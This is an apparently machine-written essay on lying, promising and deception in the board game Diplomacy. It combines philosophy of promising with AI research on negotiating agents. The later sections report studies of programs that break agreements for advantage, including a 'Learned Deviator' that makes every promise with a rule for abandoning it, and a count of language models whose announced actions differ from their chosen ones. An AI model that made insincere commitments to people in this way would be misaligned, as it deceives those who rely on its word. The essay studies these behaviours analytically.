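# Deception and Persuasion in Negotiation: When a Stated Intention Differs from the Action Taken

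## The game of Diplomacy and five test cases

Negotiators tell each other what they are going to do, but they don't always do it. When the action differs from the words, the speaker may have deceived the listener, but may also have changed plans or made a mistake. There is no general agreement about which of these cases count as deception. Persuasion means changing what someone believes, intends or does by communicating with them. A listener who does what a speaker suggested may not have been persuaded, because they may have planned to do it anyway.

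Philosophers have worked on the first question mainly by studying lying and promising. Computer scientists took up both questions later, when they began to build programs that negotiate, and several of them used Diplomacy, a board game that Allan Calhamer finished designing in 1954, as their testing ground. Its players make agreements in conversation and then write their moves in secret. When people play online, the computer keeps every message and move, so a researcher can compare what a player said with what the player did. Language models now play it too. In Every's *AI Diplomacy*, they send each other private messages before submitting secret moves.

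### The rules

Seven players each take one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The board is a map of provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. A power can keep one army or fleet for each centre it controls, and a player who reaches 18 centres wins. The draw for countries at the start is the only element of chance, according to the sixth edition of the official rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023).

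Players talk for half an hour before the first turn and a quarter of an hour before each later one. They usually go off in twos and threes to make plans, bargain, threaten and spread rumours. Each player then secretly writes an order for each army and fleet, and everyone reveals their orders at the same time. Orders are final for the turn, so nobody can change theirs after seeing another player's.

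All units are equally strong, so players need each other's help. A unit that attacks an occupied province alone fails to take it, which players call a bounce. To succeed, the attacker needs support from another unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the attack. The supporting unit may belong to a different player, but it must support the exact move that the attacker's player orders. In one rulebook example, an army in Bohemia supports a move from Munich to Silesia, but the army in Munich goes to Tyrolia instead. The support fails, and the Bohemian army wastes its turn. A player who agrees to support a neighbour therefore risks losing the use of a unit for that turn if the neighbour doesn't move as promised.

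The rules do not protect that stake. According to the publisher, Renegade Game Studios, discussions and even written agreements "do not bind a player to anything he or she may say". Calhamer (1975) likewise wrote in *Introduction to Diplomacy* that players may say what they like and that "nothing said is binding". Renegade's *Quick Start Rules* describes lying during negotiations as part of the game, but warns that a player who lies consistently will run out of willing allies.

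Game theorists call messages "cheap talk" when they bind no one and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to Diplomacy, where the next position on the board depends only on the orders, so a message can change the game only by changing what somebody orders. In the paper's experiments, programs could make agreements with one another, and those that agreed and then deviated won almost three times as often as those that always kept their agreements. Once most of the other programs retaliated against agreement-breakers, simple deviators won less often than programs that kept their agreements.

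Calhamer describes human play similarly. He says alliances are worth having, even though the rules allow players to break them, because an ally may keep their word and because a player with no alliances makes the others suspicious. Players call an attack on an ally a stab. He advises stabbing only when it will overwhelm the victim and so prevent retaliation.

### Four moments in a turn

Comparing a player's words with the same player's actions requires distinguishing four moments. First, before anyone speaks, the player has an *initial intent*, meaning the orders the player would give at that point. Second, the player sends a message. Third, the listener decides whether to believe it and what to order in response. Fourth, the speaker gives a final order.

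Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, collected evidence on all four in 24 games between people and Cicero, a Diplomacy program that Meta built. They asked the human players to enter their planned moves before each round of talks, and they kept the messages and the final orders. They also asked players to mark any incoming message they thought was a lie. These marks are the closest thing in the data to a record of what listeners believed.

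A player's initial intent may differ from the player's intention when speaking. In one example from Wongkamjan and colleagues, Germany starts the turn planning to sail to the North Sea, England suggests Sweden, and Germany goes to Sweden. Suppose Germany told England "I'm going to Sweden" after England had persuaded it. Germany would have been sincere, even though its initial intent was different. Sincerity depends on the speaker's state of mind when sending the message, and a plan entered ten minutes earlier is only indirect evidence of that.

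Sometimes a player may have no settled intention. Calhamer describes players who agree with everyone, even when the agreements conflict. One of them said that the way to say "No" in this game is to say "Yes". These players decide which agreements to keep as they write their orders.

### What a message can do

"I will be in Sweden" can be more than one kind of statement. In *A simple theory of promising*, the philosopher David Owens (2006) distinguishes three. A *prediction* tells the listener what the speaker expects to do, and the speaker can make one without having decided. Owens imagines someone who hasn't decided whether to join a demonstration but thinks they probably will, and who tells the organiser that it would be reasonable to keep them a seat on the coach. This person should not mislead the organiser, should have reasonable grounds for the prediction, and should warn the organiser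 if it is going to fail, but they have no duty to go.

A *statement of intention* reports a decision. Owens thinks a speaker who merely reports a decision has much the same duties: to be sincere, and to take reasonable steps to warn the listener after a change of mind. In a *promise*, the speaker intends to take on an obligation to do the thing and communicates that intention, so a timely warning is no longer enough. The speaker owes this obligation only to the person who received the promise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains. A speaker who wants to announce a decision without taking on the obligation can add "but I'm not promising".

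According to Owens, a promise is still a promise even if the speaker doesn't intend to keep it. The speaker deceives by taking on an obligation without meaning to fulfill it.

Diplomacy players seldom make clear whether they are reporting a decision or making a promise. "Sweden it is" could be either, and the player who typed it may not have thought about which. A wider term, *stated intention*, is useful for any message in which a speaker says what they will do, whether or not it amounts to a promise.

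Two other kinds of message need a listener's cooperation. A *proposal* suggests an action without committing the listener to anything. In one of the negotiation procedures that Kramár and colleagues gave their programs, one program proposes a contract, but there is no agreement until both sides choose the same one. An *acceptance* turns the suggestion into a commitment. Wongkamjan and colleagues treat a player who agrees to a proposed move as having explicitly said they will make it. A single message often combines a proposal with a statement of intention. When England tells Germany, "Go to Sweden and I'll support you," it proposes a move for Germany and states its own intention to support that move.

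### The running example

That exchange, adapted from Wongkamjan and colleagues, is the example used from here on. England has a fleet in Norway, and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the sea bordering Norway, Sweden and Denmark. England offers to support the German fleet into Sweden, and Germany agrees. If Germany sends the fleet anywhere else, England's support order fails.

Germany's message is the same in all five variants below. What changes is what Germany meant, what it ordered, or whether England believed it.

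1. *The planned stab.* When it agrees, Germany means to attack Norway, as it has all along. England believes the message. Germany orders the attack.
2. *The silent change of mind.* Germany means to go to Sweden when it agrees, and England believes it. Later in the turn Germany starts to worry about France. It orders the fleet to Denmark as a defence and does not tell England.
3. *The insincere promise that is kept.* Germany agrees while meaning to attack Norway. Before writing its orders it thinks better of the attack and sends the fleet to Sweden after all. England gets the move it expected.
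4. *The mistyped order.* Germany means Sweden when it agrees and still means Sweden when it sits down to write its orders, but it enters Norway by mistake. The rulebook gives no relief here, since a player must follow a legal order even after writing it in error.
5. *The disbelieved promise.* Germany agrees while meaning to attack Norway, and it attacks. England never believed a word of it.

A single German fleet attacking Norway could not dislodge the English fleet there, so Germany would need a second unit in support to capture the province. The variants concern what Germany ordered, so they apply whether or not the attack succeeds.

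### Lying, deceiving and breaking one's word

People don't distinguish these three in everyday speech, and neither does the rulebook. In one of its examples, a Russian player tells Germany that he will move out of Prussia, then orders his army to stay, and the comment is "he lied". But the example doesn't include what he intended when he spoke, and on the usual definition of lying, we would need to know that to tell whether he lied.

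No definition of lying is universally accepted. The most common one, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is roughly that to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. This depends only on what the speaker believes and intends at the time, so a pupil who falsely tells a friend that she got no homework has lied even if the friend sees through it. The statement can also be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade is in fact in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him. By this definition the prisoner lied, but he did not deceive anyone about where the man was. The case in which Germany keeps an insincere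 promise is similar, because Germany says something it believes to be false and its own later decision makes it true.

Deceiving, by contrast, requires that the listener end up with a false belief, which is why philosophers call "deceive" a success verb. They disagree about whether the speaker must also have intended that result. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul comes to think the talk is about C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers accept that a person can deceive someone inadvertently, as Steffi would have done. Many others hold that deception must be intentional, and would say only that she misled him.

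A *broken commitment* is a stated action that is missing from the speaker's final orders, whatever the reason. The term carries no accusation. An *insincere promise* is one that the speaker, when making it, does not intend to keep or believes they will not keep. "False promise" can mean either, which causes much confusion because each can occur without the other. When Germany silently changes its mind or mistypes an order, it breaks a commitment that it made sincerely. When it makes an insincere promise but keeps it anyway, it does not break a commitment.

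An observer who has only the complete log of messages and orders sees the same German message and the same German order in the planned stab, the mistyped order and the disbelieved promise. In the silent change of mind, the fleet goes to Denmark instead, but the observer cannot tell when Germany chose Denmark. Germany might have planned it from the start. Similarly, a player whose fleet attacks Norway might have intended to move to Sweden until the last minute.

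England's orders are weak evidence of what England believed. A unit that supports a move elsewhere still defends its own province, so a distrustful England could write the support order anyway if it had no better use for its fleet. Germany's own explanation may also be unreliable. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that a player who says they "typed in their order wrong, sorry!" may be lying to cover up the break. Other orders sometimes help. If a second German unit had orders to support the attack on Norway, a typing error becomes hard to believe. But even that would not show whether Germany planned the attack before or after it sent the message.

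The observer would find nothing to investigate in the insincere promise that Germany kept, because the order matches the message. In the other four variants, it does not. If deception is defined by motive or belief, the observer needs evidence from outside the log to distinguish among those four, but if it is defined only by whether the order matches the message, all four are classified alike.

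## The view that a false promise requires an insincere intention

On one widely held view, whether Germany deceived England by agreeing to go to Sweden depends on whether it meant to go when it agreed, whatever it ordered later. If it did not mean to go, its promise was false from the start, even if the fleet ended up in Sweden. This view fits the ordinary thought that people who change their minds may have let us down but haven't lied to us. It also treats promises like other statements, since someone who gets a fact wrong in good faith isn't lying either.

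### What is false when someone makes a promise

On the usual definition of lying, speakers must believe that what they say is false. This is hard to apply to promises because they concern the future. When Germany says "I'll go to Sweden", it hasn't yet written its orders and could still decide either way. Philosophers disagree about whether a statement about an undecided future is already true or false. On the usual definition, a speaker who believes it is neither can't be lying. In a parallel case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a beggar with no children says that all his children need medical attention. He is trying to deceive, but by this definition he isn't lying, because he believes the sentence is neither true nor false.

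The traditional definition of deceiving, which requires the speaker to cause a false belief on purpose, has a similar problem. If the belief in question is England's belief that the fleet will go to Sweden, nobody, including Germany, could be sure that Germany had deceived England until the players revealed their orders.

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan offered a solution in "The Intent to Deceive" (1977), an article whose definitions Mahon explains in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying*. They hold that a speaker asserts something by stating it in conditions that the speaker believes justify the listener in thinking that the speaker accepts it and wants the listener to know this. Speakers lie when they assert something that they believe to be false, or believe not to be true. On this account, liars primarily misrepresent their own minds. Chisholm and Feehan call lying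 a breach of faith, because liars get their victims to trust them and then betray that trust. England's belief about what Germany has in mind can be false when Germany speaks, so there is no need to wait for the orders.

Chisholm and Feehan's definition of deceiving is much wider than the traditional one. Like some other philosophers, they accept that deception can be unintentional. They add that a person can deceive by omission, for instance by letting someone go on believing a falsehood.

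### What a promise expresses

Speech-act theorists study what people do by speaking, such as promising, warning and giving orders. Most hold that each kind of act expresses a particular state of mind. An assertion expresses a belief, a request a desire, and a promise an intention. Expressing a state of mind, in this sense, means representing oneself as having it, so people can express intentions they don't have.

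In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle gives nine conditions for a sincere promise, listed in *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?* (Ogleznev, 2019). Some describe the setting. For example, the listener must want the thing done, and it must not be obvious that the speaker would do it anyway. Searle's "essential condition" is that speakers intend their words to place them under an obligation. His "sincerity condition" is that they intend to do what they promise.

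On this view, Germany's promise can be false because, in agreeing to go to Sweden, Germany represents itself as intending to go. If it intends to attack Norway instead, it misrepresents its intentions as soon as it sends the message, even if it later decides to keep the promise. Likewise, a promise that was sincere when Germany made it remains sincere if Germany later changes its mind.

### From promising to asserting

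This shows why Germany's promise is insincere, but not why it is a lie. On most definitions, only assertions can be lies. J. L. Austin, the founder of speech-act theory, thought at first that promising without intending to perform was "probably deceitful and doubtless wrong" but not a lie. People who say "I promise to go" make a promise by saying it, and to that extent their words can't be false.

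Marsili (2016) argues in *Lying by Promising* that such a promise is a lie. He begins with the sentence "I assert that I love pizza". Someone who says this but hates pizza is plainly lying, even though it is true that they have asserted it. The lie is in the claim that they love pizza. Similarly, whether "I promise that I will go to Sweden" is a lie depends on the claim "I will go to Sweden".

He then argues that nobody can promise to do something without also asserting that they will do it. People who say "I ate three bananas" only suggest that they ate no more than three. If they ate six, they have only misled their listeners, because they can take back the suggestion without taking back what they said. A promiser can't take back the assertion that they will act without also taking back the promise. Beddor, in *Moorean Promises*, imagines a neighbour who promises to walk your dog and then,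 when you mention the harness, protests that they never said they would walk it, only promised to. The protest makes no sense. In a similar example from Sorensen and Proops's *Kant and the King*, someone says "I promise not to drink" and a friend replies, "Good, but will you drink?" The reply is insulting because the promiser has already answered the question.

If someone who promises to do something also asserts that they will do it, the sincerity conditions of both acts apply. A sincere promise requires an intention to do the thing, and a sincere assertion requires a belief that it will happen. Marsili concludes that a promise is insincere, and therefore a lie, if the speaker does not intend to do the thing, or believes they will not do it, or both.

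He supports this with a test based on the philosopher G. E. Moore's observation that it is odd to assert something and add that you don't believe it. "I promise to go to Sweden, but I don't intend to" is odd in the same way, and so is "I promise to go to Sweden, but I don't believe I will". If intention were the only requirement, the sentence about belief should sound acceptable.

The claim that promising involves asserting can be disputed, but it matters less in Diplomacy than elsewhere because players usually write "I'll go to Sweden" without the word "promise". That sentence is already an assertion, and Marsili thinks the ordinary definition of lying covers it without further argument. Even a critic who rejects that claim about promising would have to agree that Germany lies if it writes this while believing it will not go.

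### When intention and belief come apart

People who intend to do something generally believe that they will do it, so the two parts of Marsili's condition usually give the same result. His main example of a case where they differ is a mechanic who promises to repair a car by next week. The mechanic intends to try but thinks the damage is so serious that he will almost certainly fail. He has the intention that a promise requires but not the belief that an assertion requires.

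Some philosophers would call the mechanic irrational rather than insincere. They hold that a person can't rationally intend something without believing that it will happen, which would make the belief condition largely redundant. Marsili answers that an intention is rational as long as the person regards success as a real possibility, and the mechanic hasn't ruled it out.

The opposite conflict, in which speakers intend to break a promise but expect to keep it, is harder to construct. Marsili argues that for a rational speaker it arises only with promises to refrain from something, because people can intend to do something while expecting circumstances to stop them. Suppose Germany promises England that it will not take Norway this turn. Germany intends to take Norway if it can, and orders an attack in case the English fleet leaves, but is almost certain that the fleet will stay and the attack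 will fail. Germany therefore expects to keep its promise even though it is trying to break it. If lying depended only on belief, Germany would be honest here, which seems wrong.

### What ordinary speakers call a lie

Marsili tested his account on ordinary speakers in three online experiments, which he designed with Miklos Kurthy. Each participant read one short story about two characters, Coco and Baba. In one story, Baba doesn't want Coco to drink at a party, and Coco promises not to. In the other, Coco is a mechanic. Each story had a plain version, in which Coco neither intends to keep his promise nor believes he will, and a mixed version, in which he lacks only the intention or only the belief. In the mixed version of the party story, Coco intends to drink but is almost certain he won't be able to, because he believes the hosts don't serve alcohol.

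In the first experiment, 166 U.S. residents answered yes or no to the question "Did Coco tell a lie?" In the plain versions, 77 of 81 said yes. So did 40 of the 44 who read that Coco meant to drink but expected not to, and 30 of the 41 who read that the mechanic meant to repair the car but expected to fail.

A yes-or-no question might have pushed people to call something a lie when they thought it only came close, so 104 new participants used a seven-point scale in the second experiment. On the mixed versions, 21 of 25 rated Coco on the "lie" side of the midpoint for the party, and 22 of 25 did the same for the mechanic. People might also have said "lie" because they had no other way to criticise Coco, so the 55 participants in the third experiment each read one of the mixed versions and were asked separately whether he had said something deceptive and whether he had lied. For the party,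 24 of 26 still said he had lied, and for the car, 26 of 29 did.

These strong majorities count against any definition based only on belief or only on intention. The stories also leave open whether Coco kept his promise, and the mixed party story suggests that he probably did, but most people still called the promise a lie. This is good evidence that, in ordinary usage, an insincere promise can be a lie even if the speaker keeps it.

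The experiments are much weaker evidence for the other half of the view, that a promise is a lie *only* if it is insincere. Coco is insincere in every version, so the results can't show whether people would also have called it a lie if he had meant what he said and changed his mind on the way to the party. The stories also describe Coco's thoughts outright, whereas a Diplomacy player has to guess what other players are thinking. Because the two conflicts appeared in different stories, the lower figure for the mechanic in the first experiment is hard to interpret. Marsili suggests that people judged him more gently because he was acting in good faith, but the gap had disappeared by the third experiment.

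### Whether an insincere promise is a promise

Philosophers often call insincere promises "lying promises", Immanuel Kant's term. Sorensen and Proops accuse Kant of making one. In 1794 King Friedrich Wilhelm II of Prussia threatened to punish him for any further writing on religion. Kant promised, "as Your Majesty's loyal subject", to give up lecturing and publishing on the subject. After the king died, Kant published again and explained that he had chosen the phrase carefully so that the promise bound him only during the king's lifetime. Sorensen and Proops reply that the phrase did not limit the promise. If a man bets "as a loyal German" that Germany will win more medals than France, he must pay if he loses, even if he turns out to be French.

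Accusing someone of making a lying promise requires showing that such a thing exists. Someone might object that a lying promise is no more a promise than a false friend is a friend. One reply is that "false promise" works more like "false belief", which means a real belief in something false. On this view, any insincere promises Ronald Reagan made as president were real promises, unlike those he made as an actor on stage.

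Searle also held that insincere promises are promises. To account for them, he no longer required the speaker to intend to do what is promised, only to intend that the words make the speaker *responsible* for intending to do it. Ogleznev rejects this change. He argues that a normal promise requires the intention itself, and that Searle's weaker condition does not help because sincere and insincere promises both meet it.

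But Searle needed a condition that both kinds of promise meet, since he was trying to explain why both are promises. Ogleznev's position also has an odd result. *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* (Liberman, 2020) describes a traveller who cons the people of a remote town out of their cash, promises to pay them back and disappears. If an insincere promise is not a promise, the traveller never broke one. Likewise, Germany would break no promise if it attacked Norway as it had always planned to, but it would break one if it meant to go to Sweden and later lost its nerve. More plausibly, both promises are real, and the planned attack also involves a lie.

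### How sure a promiser has to be

Germany may intend to go to Sweden and still doubt that it will. Beddor sets the highest standard for promising, which is that people should promise only what they know they will do. He points out that "I promise to walk your dog, but I don't know whether I will" sounds absurd, and that speakers of Vietnamese, Afrikaans, Serbian, Mandarin and Japanese find similar sentences absurd too. People also cite ignorance when they refuse to promise. When the North Vietnamese negotiator Lê Đức Thọ pressed Henry Kissinger in 1973 to promise faster removal of landmines, Kissinger answered, "I can't promise what I don't know."

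Beddor's knowledge requirement is a rule about when people should make promises, not a test of whether they are sincere. He accepts that a promise made without knowledge is still a promise, and he would excuse speakers who reasonably thought they knew. Marsili's standard for sincerity is much less demanding. On his account, people can sincerely assert a statement they think is probably true, and they are insincere only if they are more confident that it is false than that it is true.

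Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, defends promises that people make despite evidence of a significant chance that they will fail, such as promises to quit smoking or to stay with a spouse for life. He argues that when an action is up to us, our reasons for doing it partly determine whether it is rational to believe that we will do it. D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, reply that responsible people in such cases usually promise only to try. Marušić finds that hollow, and in an interview for 3:AM, *evidence agency and bad faith*, he asked readers to imagine telling someone they love, "I promise to try to be faithful to you."

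A Diplomacy player can doubt both whether a move will succeed and whether they will order it. Other players may block the German fleet from reaching Sweden, so a careful Germany would promise only to order the move. Germany alone decides whether to give the order. Marušić's argument applies well to that decision, because a player who asks "Will I attack England?" is deciding what to do rather than predicting it. But his argument doesn't cover a Germany that already expects to give in to temptation. If Germany thinks it will probably attack, it is insincere on Marsili's account, even if it hopes not to.

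Accounts also differ on how firm the intention must be. According to Liberman, a promise expresses a *resolution*, an intention that the speaker would not drop merely for a better offer. In her example, someone says that they promise to come to a friend's show, and do intend to, but that their plans may change if something better turns up, which doesn't sound like a promise. This matters in Diplomacy because a player may honestly intend to help an ally this turn and also intend to stab that ally as soon as that becomes advantageous. If Liberman is right, Germany is already insincere when it gives an unqualified promise to move to Sweden but intends to do so only if Norway doesn't look weak. Marsili's two conditions would not make this promise insincere, provided Germany thought the opportunity unlikely. Liberman's account better describes what England thinks it is getting, since England is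 giving up a unit's turn in reliance on the promise. Germany can avoid the problem by stating the qualification.

### The hidden intention and the missing one

A critic may object that this view makes deception impossible to observe. England can see Germany's messages and orders, but not its intentions. Any player accused of lying can claim to have changed their mind, so the view may seem useless for judging anyone.

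The complaint that intentions can't be observed confuses what deception is with how people detect it. Courts decide whether someone made a promise fraudulently by inferring what they intended, and Diplomacy players label messages as lies without seeing into the sender's mind. Such judgments may be wrong, but that doesn't mean there is no intention to judge. Identifying intention is harder with AI systems, for which researchers have had to propose formal definitions of it.

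Under this view, England can still object to the broken promise using the log alone. Liberman points out that people are not mind-readers, so a listener is entitled to take a promise at face value, and the promiser has to act as if they had really resolved to keep it. England needs evidence of what Germany intended only if it also wants to claim that Germany lied.

The critic has a better point about speakers who form no intention at all. Calhamer described players who say yes to everybody and choose among their agreements when they write their orders. Marsili sometimes says that insincere promisers intend *not* to do the thing and sometimes that they *do not* intend to do it. Calhamer's players don't intend to break any particular promise, so under the first wording they could stay honest by putting off every decision. Under the second, they are insincere because they present themselves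 as having decided when they haven't.

The belief condition alone can't account for promises made by undecided players. Suppose an undecided player has promised incompatible moves to two allies and thinks each move equally likely. The player doesn't think either promise is more likely to be broken than kept, so neither is insincere by Marsili's test of confidence. With three allies, the player thinks each promise has a one in three chance of being kept, so the test counts all three as lies. It would be strange if a player could be honest with two allies in this way but not with three.

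The wider wording avoids this, and there are good reasons to adopt it. Searle used it to distinguish sincere from insincere promises, and it matches what several philosophers say about assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Seana Shiffrin's view that people are lying if they assert something without qualification when they have no opinion about whether it is true. In another of its examples, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, some philosophers say, he has deceived her. Marsili's experiments don't settle the matter, because none of his stories has a speaker who is simply undecided. With the wider wording, the view also covers the player who says yes to everyone. Such players could still honestly say "I'll probably go to Sweden" if they thought so, since that is only a prediction.

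### Verdicts on the five cases

In the planned stab, Germany neither intends to go to Sweden nor believes that it will, so it lies. England believes the message, so Germany also deceives England about what Germany intends and where the fleet will go.

If Germany makes a sincere promise and later changes its mind, the promise was not a lie, even though Germany breaks it. But if Germany could still have warned England and chose not to, it knowingly let England go on believing something false. Chisholm and Feehan would call that silence deception by omission, though it doesn't make the original promise insincere.

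*The insincere promise that is kept.* Germany lies, even though it makes the move England expected. England is right about where the fleet will go, but for a time Germany deceives it about what Germany intends. If Hazlett is right in *Truthfulness without Truth*, the lack of harm does not make the lie acceptable. He imagines a nervous tennis player who will play badly unless she believes, falsely, that she and her opponent are evenly matched. Telling her so does her good, but he thinks there is still something bad about lying to her. He explains this by treating every lie as a kind of false promise, which reverses Marsili's explanation.

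In the case of the mistyped order, Germany means what it tells England and still means it when it writes its orders. It carelessly breaks a commitment, but it does not lie. It deceives England only if people can deceive by accident, as Chisholm and Feehan hold.

In the case of the disbelieved promise, Germany doesn't deceive England, because England never believes the message. On the usual definition, Germany still lies if it was trying to be believed. On Marsili's definition, it lies whether or not it was trying. For Chisholm and Feehan, the answer depends on whether Germany thought England would be justified in taking it to be sincere. If Germany knew that England had good reason to distrust it, it did not think this, so it asserted nothing and told no lie. The philosopher Thomas Carson objects that, on this definition, notoriously dishonest people could not lie to anyone they knew distrusted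 them.

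## The view that a broken commitment is enough

Under the previous view, most verdicts depended on Germany's intentions, which England can't see. Under a rival view, Germany deceives England if it says it will go to Sweden and then orders something else, whatever it intended. The researchers who use such definitions study negotiating programs, and they need something they can count across thousands of messages.

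*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the bluntest version of this view. It studies language models in games where each player announces an action and then privately chooses one, and it counts a player as lying whenever the two differ. The researchers assigned the announcements instead of letting the models write them, so that every model would face the same choices. A model could therefore count as lying about a plan it had never announced.

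### The test

Wongkamjan and colleagues give a similar test for Diplomacy. Write *a* for an action that a player commits to in a message, and *F* for the set of orders that the player finally submits. Then

BC(*a*, *F*) = 1 if *a* ∉ *F*, and 0 otherwise,

where "∉" means "is not in". A score of 1 marks a broken commitment.

In the running example, Germany agreed to England's proposal and so committed itself to *a*, the order that sends the German fleet from the Skagerrak to Sweden. The score is 1 if Germany orders the fleet to Norway instead, and it is also 1 if Germany orders the fleet to Denmark because it is worried about France.

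The test depends only on the orders a power gives, not on their results. England promised to support the German fleet and its final orders include that support, so England scores 0 even though the support achieved nothing. Germany would also score 0 if it ordered the move to Sweden and another power's fleet blocked that move.

Taken literally, the formula is hard to apply to promises not to do something. In one of the study's games, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear and then moved in. The game has no order for keeping a province clear, so an observer has to look for an order that breaks the promise, not for a promised order that is missing. The researchers' software still flagged this case as a broken commitment.

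The test also mishandles withdrawn promises. Suppose Germany agrees to go to Sweden and, five minutes later, tells England that it needs the fleet in Denmark after all. Germany never orders the move to Sweden, so its first message still scores 1. Wongkamjan and colleagues can't want that result, since they are concerned with changes of plan that the player does not communicate. The test needs a rule that a timely warning cancels the commitment.

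### Why a silent change of mind counts

Wongkamjan and colleagues start from a broader idea of deception, as manipulating an opponent's perceptions to gain an advantage. Measuring that would require knowing what England believed before and after Germany's message, so they study two easier parts, broken commitments and lies, and leave the rest to future work. They also accept that a broken commitment can be an honest mistake.

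They nevertheless call it deception when Germany goes to Denmark without telling England. They grant that Germany may not have intended to deceive, but argue that its conduct "alters the listener's beliefs and affects decision-making". For example, England might decide to support the German fleet because of the agreement.

This reason needs some revising, because a promise that the speaker makes sincerely and keeps also changes the listener's beliefs, and nobody objects to that. The objection must be that England's belief became false and Germany let England act on it.

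Even with this repair, the reason and the formula don't match, because the reason concerns England's beliefs and the formula doesn't include them. If England disbelieves a promise that Germany then breaks, the score is 1 although nobody's beliefs have changed. If Germany makes an insincere promise and then keeps it, the score is 0 although for a while England was wrong about Germany's plans. Anyone who finds the reason convincing should define deception by its effect on the listener and treat a broken commitment as evidence of that effect.

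### Finding the commitments in 24 games

Wongkamjan and colleagues applied the test to games they organised. Each of the 24 games had two to four human players, and Cicero took the remaining seats, for a total of 69 human seats and 99 Cicero seats. The researchers recruited the human players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Players knew they would face a program but had to guess which powers it controlled. They had ten minutes to talk in each movement turn, and most games ended after about fourteen such turns.

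People wrote 7,395 of the 27,665 messages in the games. The researchers asked the human players for their plans, but they could log Cicero's directly because it bases its messages on a set of planned moves. They collected 3,960 sets of plans in all. The broken-commitment test uses none of them, even though they are the study's best evidence of what players had in mind before they wrote.

The test requires a list of the actions players committed to, but players don't write in the game's notation. In the exchange behind the running example, England tells Germany that it could take St Petersburg from Russia by being in Sweden next turn, and adds, "I will support you there." A reader has to know who is writing and where the units are to work out the order England means, which is for its fleet in Norway to support the German fleet's move from the Skagerrak to Sweden.

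To automate this step, the researchers used abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who does what to whom in a sentence. Annotators marked up 8,878 utterances from earlier games between people. About half, such as "Lemme think about your idea", contained no move. Of the rest, only 598 gave complete information, while the others left out something, such as where a unit was or what the speaker was agreeing to. The researchers then trained a parser on these examples, and its score for matching the annotators' markup rose from 22.8 to 66.6 out of 100.

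Comparing words with actions avoids guessing at motives, but it still requires interpreting what the words committed the speaker to, as the parser's mistakes show. In one game, Turkey said it would join a plan if Italy retreated from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy replied that it would do so if its unit in Serbia was dislodged. The parser misread this as a promise to move *to* Serbia, and the software flagged Italy for deception when it didn't go there. About half of the software's deception flags were wrong.

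### Contracts as sets of permitted actions

Kramár and colleagues avoided that difficulty because their programs negotiated in a formal language. In their model, an action is a complete set of orders for all of a player's units. A contract between players *i* and *j* is a pair of sets, (*R*ᵢ, *R*ⱼ), containing the legal actions that the contract permits each player to take. A player violates the contract by choosing any action outside its set. Each contract covers only the next turn.

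This model handles promises not to act as easily as promises to act. In the paper's example, a contract forbids the Red player to move from the Ruhr to Burgundy and requires Red to move from Piedmont to Marseilles. Red's restricted set contains every action that satisfies both conditions.

The programs used two kinds of contract. Under a *Peace contract*, neither side may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help any other unit do so. The second kind allows each side only one specific action.

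Whether Germany has broken its commitment depends on the contract. Under a Peace contract with England, attacking Norway is a violation because an English fleet is there, but moving to Denmark to guard against France is not, provided that England neither occupies nor owns Denmark. If the contract fixes every German order, both moves violate it, and so does a last-minute change to the orders of an army on the Russian border, even if the change makes no difference to England.

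### Programs that break their contracts

Kramár and colleagues first made the contracts binding. Programs that could negotiate then won up to 2.5 times as often as otherwise identical programs that could not. The researchers next let some programs break their contracts.

The *Simple Deviator* negotiates exactly like the programs that keep their contracts, but chooses its orders as if it had never agreed to anything and without assuming that its partners will keep their side. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) describes it as a program that "forgets" its agreements. It sometimes keeps a contract anyway, because the orders it chooses happen to be permitted. It won considerably more often than programs that always kept their contracts.

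A more calculating program, the *Conditional Deviator*, simulates the next turn on the assumption that its partners will keep their word. It compares the best action that breaks its contracts with the best action that respects them, and breaks them whenever the simulation predicts a gain. It won two to three times as often as programs that kept their contracts.

The researchers then gave the other programs ways to respond to a deviator. Some refused to deal with it for the rest of the game, and others, the *Sanctioning Agents*, tried to harm it. A normal program chooses the action that gives it the best chance of winning. After a violation, a Sanctioning Agent instead maximises its own chance of winning minus the deviator's. Sanctions removed most of the Conditional Deviators' advantage, and reversed it when Sanctioning Agents outnumbered them.

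The last program, the *Learned Deviator*, keeps its contracts until breaking one would bring a large enough gain and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. The researchers tuned both thresholds in games against six Sanctioning Agents. With Peace contracts, the best version honoured 99.8% of its agreements and won 1.7% more often than its opponents. With contracts that specified every order, it honoured 99.7% and won 1.0% more often. In the Peace games where it did deviate, it waited on average until turn 82 of about 101, and it won 53% of those games.

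The experiments measured how often programs kept their agreements. Kramár and colleagues conclude that the communication in these games was almost entirely truthful, and Bachrach and Kramár likewise say that sanctions help keep the programs honest. Both claims assume that dishonesty consists in breaking agreements. The Learned Deviator makes every agreement with a rule already in place for abandoning it when it would gain enough by doing so. If Liberman is correct that a promise expresses a resolve not to drop the plan for a better offer, all of the Learned Deviator's promises are insincere, including those it keeps.

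### Public commitments

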